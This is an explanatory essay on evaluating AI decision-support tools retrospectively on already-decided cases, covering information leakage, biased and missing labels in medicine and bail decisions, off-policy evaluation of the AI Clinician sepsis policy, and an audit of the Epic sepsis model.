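# Evaluating AI decision support retrospectively on cases whose outcomes are known

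## What it means to test a decision aid on cases already decided

A decision aid gives a prediction or recommendation to a person, who then makes the decision. Testing one retrospectively means running it on cases that people have already decided, such as those of past patients or defendants, or on forecasting questions that have since resolved. The tool receives each case as if it were still open, and the tester, who has the rest of the file, compares the tool's output with what happened.

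Most published replays come from medicine. The review *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* (2026) counts as decision support any health software that turns a patient's data into a prediction or recommendation a clinician can act on. The clinician still makes the decision, and in the United States this affects how the software is regulated. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), some of this software is not regulated as a medical device, but only if, among other conditions, professionals can review the basis for a recommendation themselves and need not rely primarily on it. In courts the aid is usually a risk score, an estimate of the chance that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit a new offence if released. The judge may follow or ignore it.

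Developers like replays because they don't have to wait for outcomes. A court tool that predicts re-arrest within two years needs at least two years of live testing before anyone can score it, while an archive already holds the answers. Replays also make it easier to test a tool on many cases. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (2026) tested seven language models on 39,375 patients whom doctors at a hospital in Thessaloniki had already sorted by urgency, a comparison that would be very hard to stage in a working emergency department. A tool can also make dangerous mistakes in a replay without hurting anyone, which matters because no hospital would let an untested agent treat patients and no court should let an untested score decide who goes to jail. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (2026), an AI agent called MIRA ordered tests,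 prescribed drugs and scheduled procedures for more than 500 past emergency cases inside a sealed-off imitation of a hospital record system.

### The steps of a replay

The tester chooses the cases and sets a decision time for each, which is the moment when someone would have needed the tool's advice. The tester then rebuilds the inputs as they stood at that moment, runs the tool, and scores its output against a recorded answer, called the label.

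Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested o1, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, on cases already decided. Their preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), describes the procedure in detail. They drew 80 patients at random from two weeks of emergency admissions at a Boston hospital; the published analysis covers 76. Each patient had three decision times: triage by a nurse, evaluation by an emergency physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care. The researchers took the text for each stage from the hospital's record. The triage text included little more than age, sex, complaint, vital signs and the nurse's notes, and the later stages added examinations, laboratory results, imaging reports and doctors' notes. The model and two experienced physicians received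 the same text and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians read each patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, to settle the final diagnosis, then graded all the lists without knowing who or what had written them.

At triage, o1's list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it for 67.1% of patients, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. At admission, the figures were 81.6% for o1 and 78.9% and 69.7% for the physicians.

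The text at admission included the admitting doctors' assessment and plan, so the 81.6% partly measures how well o1 reads those doctors' conclusions. The physicians in the comparison had the same information, so it is still valid. The sample also contained only patients whom the hospital later admitted, so the triage result applies to a group that neither staff nor a live tool could have identified at triage.

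### One patient on a timeline

An invented patient helps show where a replay can go wrong. She is 71, has a cough and a fever, and arrives at a hospital that is considering an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Suppose the hospital defines sepsis as Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did when they tested a widely used alarm in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Under this definition, sepsis begins once a doctor has ordered both antibiotics and a culture of blood or another body fluid, and a short score for breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state has worsened by at least two points.

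| Time | Event | Role in a replay |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 14:00 | She arrives; a clerk enters her age, sex and complaint | Fair input |
| 14:10 | A nurse measures her first vital signs | Fair input if it is in the record by 14:30 |
| 14:30 | The doctor is about to choose tests and treatment | Decision time: the tool runs, and live advice could change everything below |
| 15:05 | The doctor orders a blood culture and antibiotics | Leak if it enters the inputs; also part of the label |
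| 17:40 | Her breathing quickens and her blood pressure drops; she now meets the definition | Label set |
| Saturday | She goes home | Length of stay becomes known |
| The next week | A coder finalises the billing codes | Leak if they enter the inputs; sometimes the label instead |

Three questions follow from this timeline, and a reader can put them to any replay.

If a decision was made at 14:30, the tool should receive only what someone could have known then, but the file a researcher opens later holds the whole week. Leakage is any route by which information from after the decision time reaches the tool, and billing codes are the clearest example. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who arrives with unspecified abdominal pain, is found to have appendicitis, develops septic shock and dies after a cardiac arrest.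 On the first day, only the pain is on record. A model that receives the final list of codes also gets the cardiac arrest, which makes its prediction of death look misleadingly accurate.

Other leaks are harder to spot. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (2024) gives the example of a tool that takes antibiotic orders as an input and so can pick up the doctor's suspicion. *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* (2026) found that many models nominally meant for use around the time of insertion took as an input how long the catheter eventually stayed in. In one reviewed study, that was 21 days for infected patients and 7 for the rest. Language models can also memorise cases, because their training data may already contain the case or its outcome.

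Time stamps don't always show when information became available. If a nurse measures vital signs at 14:10 but enters them at 14:50, they may be stamped 14:10, even though no tool could have used them for a decision made in between. Ramadan and colleagues therefore advise developers to fix the prediction time in advance and use the time when the record system stored each item. *Explainable Multimodal Machine Learning Predicts 90-Day Treatment Failure in Older Patients* (2026), a study of pelvic fractures, was similarly strict. It set each patient's decision time after the first scan and tests, within 24 hours of admission and before the first treatment decision, and excluded all later information, including where the patient went on discharge.

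The label can be an unfair standard for judging a model because it can depend on what the decision-maker did. Two of the three parts of the sepsis definition are things the doctor did. Had the doctor taken the woman's illness for flu and ordered nothing, she could have been just as sick, but the label would still be "no sepsis" and an alarm at 14:30 would count as a mistake. Labels based on billing codes have a similar problem. *Validation of a machine learning algorithm for early severe sepsis prediction* (2020), a replay on data from 461 US hospitals, required a code before a patient could count as severely septic, so patients whom nobody diagnosed could end up among the negatives. In the Thessaloniki study, the label was the urgency level that the doctor on duty had assigned. The best models matched it for 61.7% of patients, but this measures agreement with those doctors, so a model with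 better judgement would score lower for disagreeing with them. Some cases have no label at all. When a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns what that person would have done if released, a problem known as selective labels.

A replay leaves out how staff would respond to the tool, so its result might not hold in live use. In the replay, the doctor orders antibiotics at 15:05 whatever the tool puts out at 14:30. With the tool running live, an alert might bring the antibiotics forward by half an hour. The patient's blood pressure might then never drop, she would never meet the definition, and a correct alert would be counted as a false alarm. The doctor might also dismiss the alert after a day of false ones, or might already have decided on antibiotics. A silent trial, in which the tool runs on live patients while its output stays hidden from staff, gives the tool realistic inputs but still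 leaves out these reactions.

### Scoring the output

Two measures recur in this literature. Suppose two of five patients develop sepsis. The tool assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 to those two patients, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 to the other three.

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the tool ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. This example has six pairs of one positive and one negative case. The patient at 0.9 outranks all three negatives and the patient at 0.4 outranks two of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

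The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for sepsis and 0 for no sepsis, so lower is better:

(0.1² + 0.6² + 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1²) / 5 = 0.78 / 5 = 0.156

Halving all five probabilities doesn't change their ranking, so the AUC, which depends only on ranking, stays the same. The Brier score worsens to 0.209 because it also depends on how closely the probabilities match how often the outcome occurs.

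When the outcome is rare, a low Brier score is easy to get and can make a tool look better than it is. In *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021) tested sepsis models at regular intervals during hospital stays, with about 750 sepsis-free intervals for every one that led to sepsis. One model had a Brier score of almost 0 on the sepsis-free intervals and 0.995 on the others, so it gave nearly everyone a probability close to zero. Averaged over all intervals, its score comes to about 0.0013. A tool that always predicted zero would score as well. The model still had an AUC of 0.70, so its ranking contained some information that its probabilities did not show.

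The AUC depends heavily on which predictions the tester counts. Tuttle and colleagues studied version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm that produces a new score every 15 minutes. The usual method counts only the highest score from each hospital stay, taken from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and from the whole stay for everyone else. On 31,951 stays, this gave an AUC of 0.86. When the researchers evaluated the same stays hour by hour, checking each time whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUC fell to 0.62 and false alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24.

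Evaluators can use the usual method only if they already know when the sepsis began. The method does not count early false alarms in patients who later develop sepsis. Later information therefore affects the result even though the tool never receives it. I would not treat 0.62 as a measure of the alarm's true quality.

Tuttle and colleagues cite a prospective study of the same alarm in four other hospital systems, where AUCs were 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions over a 12-hour window.

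### Three claims a test might support

A good result from a replay with clean inputs, a fair label and a sensible score supports the claim that the tool predicts well. People often want it to support two further claims, that people decide better with the tool and that outcomes improve.

The reception of the Boston study shows how easily a result about diagnosis can be mistaken for one about decisions. Its press release said the model had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of machine learning at the University of Surrey, objected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task had been to write lists of diagnoses for a second opinion, without making real-time decisions or managing patients. Brodeur and colleagues themselves call the emergency room experiment a proof of concept,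 because decisions there often depend on urgency, immediate treatment and where to send the patient. They ask for prospective trials.

An accurate tool can leave its users' decisions almost unchanged. Brodeur and colleagues reprint scores from an earlier experiment on six diagnostic cases, in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, had a median score of 92% on its own. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, and doctors with only conventional resources scored 74%. *Early development of decision support systems based on artificial intelligence* (Vasey, 2023) reviews 37 studies and reports no robust evidence that AI support improved clinicians' diagnoses. These studies are too old to establish whether current language models help, but they show that the claim that a tool improves its users' decisions needs its own evidence.

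Better decisions may not make patients healthier. In sepsis care, the review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) found the most consistent benefits in measures of process, such as how quickly patients receive antibiotics. A few studies also linked AI alarms to lower mortality, but according to the review, improvements in process do not necessarily improve patients' outcomes. To learn whether an alarm would have helped the 71-year-old woman, researchers would have to compare patients whose doctors received the alarm with similar patients whose doctors did not. Records from before the hospital installed the alarm cannot provide this comparison, because no doctor had received it yet.

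## What past records can and cannot show in principle

Even a replay with clean inputs runs into the selective labels problem, because a useful tool will sometimes recommend a different decision from the one on file. However carefully the records are prepared, they can't show what would have happened if the tool's recommendation had been followed in those cases.

### The missing outcome

Let D be a judge's decision, with D = 0 for release and D = 1 for detention. Each defendant has two potential outcomes. Y(0) is 1 if the defendant would fail to appear in court after release, and 0 otherwise. Y(1) is defined the same way for detention. The file contains only Y(D), the outcome under the judge's actual decision. For a detained defendant this is Y(1), which is of little interest because people in jail can rarely miss a hearing. A risk score is supposed to predict Y(0), which is counterfactual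 for everyone the judge detained.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) explains that released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants, so a score's accuracy on them need not hold for the rest. The problem is common outside the courts. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, give the example of a bank, which learns whether an applicant defaults only if it grants the loan and the applicant accepts it. A hospital may learn that a patient had a heart attack only if a doctor ordered the test.

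Filling in missing outcomes from similar cases goes wrong when the judge knew something that the file leaves out. The method assumes that detained defendants would have failed to appear as often as released defendants with the same recorded age, charge and history. Imagine 200 defendants with identical records. For 150 of them, a relative comes to court and promises to bring them back. The judge releases those 150, and 9 (6%) fail to appear. Nobody comes for the other 50, and the judge detains them. If 15 of these 50 would have failed to appear, the true rate for the whole group is 24 in 200, or 12%, but the method gives 6%. More data of the same kind would not help, because the files don't record whether a relative came to court.

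Economists and statisticians call such a fact, which affects both the decision and the outcome, an unobserved confounder. The error can also go the other way. If a judge detains people for being surly, and surliness has nothing to do with their reliability, the detained defendants may be no riskier than those released, or even less risky.

In medicine, the usual confounder is how sick the patient looks. Doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively, and sicker patients die more often, so if the file records severity poorly, a helpful treatment can appear to increase deaths.

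### How far the records narrow the answer

An invented example shows how much a replay can establish without assuming anything about the missing outcomes. Judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 70 of those released fail to appear. An algorithm would release a slightly different 700.

| | Algorithm would release | Algorithm would detain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released | 600 people, 36 failures | 100 people, 34 failures |
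| Judge detained | 100 people, failures unknown | 200 people, failures unknown |

The judges' failure rate is 70 in 700, or 10%. The judges detained 100 of the people whom the algorithm would release. If all 100 had been released and appeared in court, the algorithm's failure rate would be 36 in 700, or 5.1%. If none had appeared, it would be 136 in 700, or 19.4%. The records are compatible with any rate between these, so the algorithm might nearly halve the failure rate or nearly double it.

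The 600 people whom both the judges and the algorithm would release don't affect the comparison, which depends on the 100 people only the judges released and the 100 only the algorithm would release. The judges' 100 had 34 failures, so the two tie if 34 of the algorithm's 100 would have failed. A replay that scored the algorithm only on the 600 would report a failure rate of 6% but would not show whether the algorithm does better than the judges.

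To get a narrower range, an evaluator has to assume something about the people in jail. Rambachan and colleagues organise the options around one quantity, the difference in risk between detained and released people who have the same record x:

δ(x) = P(Y(0) = 1 | detained, x) − P(Y(0) = 1 | released, x)

Setting δ to zero means assuming that judges used no relevant information beyond the file. Leaving δ free gives the worst-case range. Between these extremes, an evaluator can assume that detained people's risk is at most some multiple of their released counterparts' risk. Suppose released defendants with records like those of the 100 failed to appear 6% of the time.

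| Assumption about the 100 | Failures among them | Algorithm's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100 | 5.1% to 19.4% |
| Same risk as released people with similar records | 6 | 6.0% |
| One to three times that risk | 6 to 18 | 6.0% to 7.7% |
| One to six times that risk | 6 to 36 | 6.0% to 10.3% |

The algorithm loses its advantage once the detained people are about 5.7 times as risky as their files suggest (34% rather than 6%). Rambachan and colleagues call this kind of threshold a breakdown level. It doesn't settle whether judges have enough hidden information to cancel the algorithm's advantage, but it lets people who know the courts debate a specific question, which is whether judges could really spot people with a 34% risk among those whose files suggest 6%.

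The choice of assumption can change conclusions in practice. Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. If unobserved confounding were ignored, a benchmark credit score would appear more accurate for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones. They then calculated how much confounding would make this gap disappear across all applications, including those with no observed repayment record.

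Other data can also narrow the range. A lender may know whether a rejected applicant later defaulted on someone else's credit card. Suppose 5% of rejected applicants did, and that 90% of accepted applicants either defaulted on both the card and the loan or on neither. If the same 90% holds for rejected applicants, between 5% and 15% of them would have defaulted on the loan. Courts sometimes assign cases randomly to stricter and more lenient judges, which offers a different remedy.

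Another option is to trust the experts where they all agree. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that some defendants have practically no chance of release. In New Hampshire, for instance, a person arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail. No released defendants resemble these people, so their outcomes can't be imputed from similar cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed using the experts' prediction as the label wherever the estimated chance of observing an outcome is below 5%.

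One study added labels based on expert agreement to records of calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate and the county observes later placements outside the home only for the investigated calls. On the real data, the added labels made little difference to measured performance. In a partly simulated version, where staff correctly screened out many calls, a model that learned only from investigated calls did badly on the others, and testing it on investigated calls alone did not reveal the problem. The method depends on experts being right when they agree, so a prejudice they all share would enter the labels. It also does not address unrecorded facts in the cases where experts differ.

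Recent theoretical work still relies on such assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only a range of possible values when the judge may have seen more than the file contains. To obtain a single value, it assumes that the recorded facts explain which labels are missing and that every kind of case has some chance of being labeled.

Even so, a range can be enough to reject a tool. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) studied 1,891 first-arrest cases from a bail experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The experiment randomised whether the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants on age and criminal history and recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit. No group of defendants had their bail set by the score alone, so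 the researchers had to compute bounds to assess that option.

The judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, and in most of those the recommendation was harsher than the judge's decision. This made the bounds more useful, because when a tool would recommend bail for someone the judge released, the file shows whether that person went on to offend. The missing outcomes are those of people the tool would have treated more leniently than the judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the score alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. They found a similar result for Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, given the same inputs. They generally found no statistically significant difference in the opposite mistake, releasing people who then commit crimes. These are interim results covering about 40% of the enrolled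 cases, and Llama 3 is too old to represent current models.

### Scoring a tool that recommends actions

A treatment tool raises the same problem with more possible actions. If a doctor can choose among 25 combinations of doses, each patient has 25 potential outcomes, and the patient's record contains only one of them. The evaluator wants to know the value of a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every patient record. The value is the average outcome if every patient received the action the policy recommends.

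This is easy when past decisions were random. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, worked on the front page of Yahoo, where a share of visitors saw a lead article that the system had picked at random. To score a new policy, they went through the log one visit at a time, kept the visits where the policy would have picked the article that the visitor actually saw, and threw out the rest. The estimate is simply the average over the visits they kept:

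estimated value = clicks in matching visits / number of matching visits

Chance alone decided which visits match, so the kept visits are a fair sample of all visits. With K equally likely articles, the method keeps about one visit in K. Li and colleagues proved that a long enough log gives an unbiased estimate. They also proved that for a fixed policy the error shrinks with the square root of the log's length, so halving the error takes four times as many visits.

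The researchers also checked the method against live results. Their log for ten days in November 2009 held about 40 million events, with about 20 articles available at any moment, so a policy's choice would match the article shown in roughly 2 million of them. Over the same days, Yahoo served other visitors using its own policy, and the click rate the researchers estimated from the random log was very close to the live rate on each day. This is unusually good evidence for a retrospective test, but it depends on Yahoo having randomised. Yahoo could do so because a wrong article only loses a click, whereas no hospital could hand out blood pressure drugs that way.

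Doctors choose treatments for reasons, so some matches are likelier than others. Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for this. The propensity p(D | X) is the probability that a doctor would choose action D for a patient with record X. Each matching patient counts in inverse proportion to it:

V(π) = (1/n) × Σ 1[π(Xᵢ) = Dᵢ] × Yᵢ / p(Dᵢ | Xᵢ)

Here π is the policy, n is the number of patients, and the bracket equals 1 when the policy and the doctor agree and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 patients have the same record and doctors gave a drug to 20 of them, of whom 16 survived. Under the policy "give the drug", each of the 20 counts five times, once for themselves and four times for patients who did not receive the drug. The estimated survival rate is 16 × 5 / 100, or 80%.

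The formula works only if doctors used no relevant facts outside the record. If they gave the drug to the 20 patients who looked strongest, the 80% estimate is too optimistic. The formula also requires overlap, meaning that for each kind of patient, doctors must sometimes have done what the policy recommends. If they never did, the propensity is zero and there are no patients to reweight.

Weak overlap causes high variance. If only one of the 100 patients received the drug, that patient counts 100 times, and the estimated survival rate is either 0% or 100%, depending on whether that patient lived. Evaluators also have to estimate the propensities, since doctors don't record how likely they were to choose each treatment. A small error in a small propensity can change the weight a lot.

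Treatment in intensive care is a series of decisions, which makes all of this much worse. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the version of the weight for a patient with several decision times:

w = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / p(aₜ | sₜ)

For each step t, we divide the probability that the policy takes the recorded action a for a patient in state s by the probability that doctors take it. The weight is the product of these ratios over all steps, and the general method is called importance sampling. With a single step and a policy that always picks one action, it reduces to the inverse-propensity formula.

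For such a policy, a single disagreement with the record at any point in the stay makes the product zero and removes the patient from the estimate. If the policy and the record agree with probability one half at each of ten steps, they agree at all ten with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or one in 1,024. About ten patients would then remain from an archive of 10,000, each representing about a thousand.

### The AI Clinician

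The best-known attempt to score a treatment policy this way concerns sepsis. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) built a system that recommends doses. They used reinforcement learning, a method that searches for the sequence of actions with the greatest long-run reward.

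Komorowski and colleagues developed the system on 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. They divided each stay into four-hour steps and assigned the patient's measurements at each step to one of 750 states. The 25 possible actions combined five dose levels for fluids with five for vasopressors. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death. They estimated from the records how patients moved between states after each action, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and solved for the policy with the highest expected reward.

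On the test hospitals, the doctors' own treatment had an estimated value of 56.9, compared with 84.5 for the AI Clinician's policy. If we ignore the model's small discount on later rewards, these values correspond to mortality of about 22% and 8%. An effect that large should itself raise suspicion. Komorowski and colleagues note that all attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to develop new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had failed.

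Such an estimate can rest on very few patients. Gottesman and colleagues examined this problem earlier in 2018, using the Boston data and a policy built in much the same way, with 750 states and 25 actions. Three of the AI Clinician's developers, including Komorowski, were among the co-authors. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a treatment history that matched the learned policy throughout. These patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for all patients.

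Komorowski and colleagues knew that mismatches would eliminate most of their data, so they softened the policy to take its recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time. Every patient then keeps a weight above zero, but this recovers very little information. If the 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, a single disagreement makes the numerator of a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would, so a few closely matching patients can still dominate the result.

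They also used weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This keeps estimates within the possible range. In experiments by Gottesman and colleagues, unweighted estimates missed that range by many orders of magnitude. But weighting introduces bias. When Gottesman and colleagues applied a weighted estimator to a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors, that policy appeared to outperform all the others, including the doctors'. Only patients who had received neither treatment matched this policy, and doctors leave patients untreated when they are not very sick.

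The AI Clinician paper contains the same anomaly. In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed that a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the AI Clinician's 500 model runs. They argued that the AI Clinician benefits from a similar distortion. Some patients die despite the best available care, and those deaths count against the doctors. If the AI Clinician would have treated such patients differently, their deaths get almost no weight in its score.

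Jeter and colleagues also tried to reproduce the system. In one patient's record, their version recommended no treatment for hours while blood pressure stayed below the usual target. They suspected the four-hour steps as well. A patient's pressure can collapse and recover on a vasopressor within one step. The summary of that step then shows normal pressure alongside a vasopressor, and a system could learn to give the drug to people who don't need it.

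In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed that the no-drug score reflects only the healthiest patients. They said this does not explain their own result, since the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. They objected that the reproduction used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, and that a single patient's chart proves nothing. They added that the system mostly recommends treatments doctors already use, since in 513 of the 750 states more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched its recommendation.

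The objections to the reproduction are fair, but the defence of the score is weaker. A policy can differ greatly from "no drugs" and still match an unrepresentative set of patients. A 5% match rate is also low for a sequence of decisions, because two such steps in a row match only once in 400 times. The reply itself accepts that where the AI and the doctors differ, the data allow little inference about who was right. Another sign of fragility is that when the original paper kept the AI policy fixed and re-estimated the doctors' behaviour 500 times, the AI's lower confidence bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in only 66.4% of the runs.

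The paper's second line of evidence does not use importance weights. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and it rose as the gap grew in either direction. The resulting U-shaped curve seems to show that the recommended dose is best. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for their learned policy, for random doses and for no treatment. They got a U each time, and for vasopressors they could not tell the three curves apart.

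The reason is confounding by severity. The sickest patients receive by far the largest doses and die most often. Most recommended doses are tiny by comparison, so the gap between the actual and recommended dose mostly measures how much the patient received. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged another flaw in their version, which averages the gap over the stay. A patient who got a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little therefore counts as a perfect match.

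Gaps in the data can make a policy harmful as well as hard to score. The policies that Gottesman and colleagues trained tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm favoured something doctors had hardly ever tried. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) warns that evaluation might not reveal this problem. Doctors rarely withhold treatment from critical patients, so a policy that always did so would give those patients' deaths weights close to zero and could score very well. The researchers decided not to use this kind of evaluation.

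The AI Clinician also had a time-stamp leak, because the database dates laboratory results from when staff took the sample. Komorowski and colleagues disclosed this in the original paper, where they also called for prospective trials. In their reply, they described the system as nowhere near ready for use as a medical device.

Some later work repeated the retrospective approach. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) presented an "AI Clinician II" and reported that it beat both the doctors and the original AI Clinician on several retrospective estimators. For one of these, the researchers limited each patient's importance ratio to between 10⁻³⁰ and 10¹⁰, which gives an idea of how unequal the weights can be. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) introduced an interactive tool that shows clinicians the AI Clinician's recommendations. It notes that newer sepsis models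 depend on the same kind of evaluation, so reliable benchmarks of their performance "remain elusive".

Gottesman and colleagues suggest using old records to find the best of the decisions that doctors already make and to propose small changes worth testing. They advise researchers to report how many patients effectively contribute to an estimate, and to consider policies that offer several acceptable actions, since more patients' treatment will then match the policy. Even a policy close to current practice may match few patients. When they scored one that always took the doctors' most common action in each state, only 167 of the 3,855 patients had treatment that matched it from beginning to end.

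## Audits that remove information recorded after the decision

The basic audit for leakage deletes from the tool's input everything recorded after the decision, then scores the tool again on the same cases and labels. A fall in performance suggests that the tool had been relying on information that would not have been available when the decision was made. Because evaluators can run this test on existing records, leakage is easier to deal with than the missing outcomes of treatments that patients never received.

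An evaluator who has the training data can drop an input that may have been recorded after the decision, such as billing codes, and retrain the model without it. Hospitals usually can't retrain a commercial tool, but if it produces a new score every few minutes, they can evaluate only the scores produced before the decision.

### The Epic sepsis model

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports an audit of this kind for the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems includes the model in its medical record software, which serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to the company's chief executive, cited in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. Version 1 uses a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs, to give each patient a score from 0 to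 100.

The audit covered 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020. Patients developed sepsis in 3,766 of them, or 4.9%. The record system had calculated a score every 20 minutes during each stay, so no score used information recorded after it was calculated. For each stay, the researchers took the highest score before a cutoff, and they varied only the cutoff. They treated a score of 6 or more as an alert, as the hospital did.

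The strictest cutoff was the first sign that doctors were already acting on a suspicion of sepsis. That sign could be an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
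| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 has little bearing on an early warning system because it counts high scores in patients who already have sepsis as successes. The 0.62 is also flawed, even though every score precedes the label, because in 84.8% of the sepsis stays doctors had ordered one of the four tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. When scores recorded after those orders were removed, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same as the share among all patients.

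In the invented case from the first section, the 71-year-old's doctor orders a blood culture and antibiotics at 15:05, and she meets the definition of sepsis at 17:40. The usual test counts a high score at 16:00 as an early warning, although her doctor ordered treatment 55 minutes earlier. The order can also raise the score, because version 1 of the model uses antibiotics as an input. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspected that some of the model's data encode "clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

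Results for the separate orders fit this explanation. When Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before the blood culture order, the AUC was 0.53. A culture order may indicate that the doctor strongly suspects sepsis. Counting only scores from before the fluid order gave an AUC of 0.61, just below the original 0.62. But fewer than 30% of sepsis patients had a fluid order, and it typically came a few minutes after they met the criteria, so this cutoff removed few scores.

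An earlier cutoff also leaves the model with less data, which would hurt even a model that ignored doctors' behaviour. The typical sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on file at the first sign of treatment and 79 on meeting the criteria. To check the effect of having less data, Kamran and colleagues divided sepsis patients into five groups by the number of orders on file when treatment began. In every group, the model did worse when judged on its predictions from before treatment than on those from before the patient met the criteria. The gap was smaller for patients with more orders.

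They also built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the two cutoffs, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. On this comparison, about 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop comes from having to predict earlier and about 0.06 from its reliance on orders. The split is rough because nursing scores may partly reflect nurses' own suspicions.

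The value of 0.47 means that the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance, but this may be a product of the scoring. The highest score in a stay tends to rise with the number of scores. Kamran and colleagues report order times only for patients with sepsis, so they presumably used whole stays for everyone else. An earlier cutoff would then give sepsis patients fewer chances at a high score without changing the other patients' chances. The same problem would affect the comparison model, so the contrast between the two models is more reliable than either number alone.

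The cutoff at the antibiotic order may also come too early for some patients. A quarter of the orders preceded the sepsis criteria by more than 11 hours, and some of those may have been for a different problem. Researchers also disagree about when sepsis begins, which affects the cutoff based on the sepsis criteria.

Michigan researchers had already given Epic's sepsis model a less demanding test at the same hospital. In 2021, they found an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 on Epic's fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Epic told Tech Brew (2021) that the researchers' scenario lacked the validation and tuning hospitals need to do before deployment.

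Its reply to the 2024 audit was different. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and had published findings of 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis. The spokesperson said they had also found that patients received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner, with no increase in antibiotic use.

Both the audit and those studies could be right. A doctor may order a lactate test and then get busy with other patients, and an alert could speed up the antibiotics even though it adds nothing to the doctor's suspicion. Kamran and colleagues, however, cite another study in which the model did not lead to earlier antibiotics. Epic's reply concerns what happens when staff see the alerts, so it doesn't rebut the finding that version 1 failed to pick out patients before doctors did.

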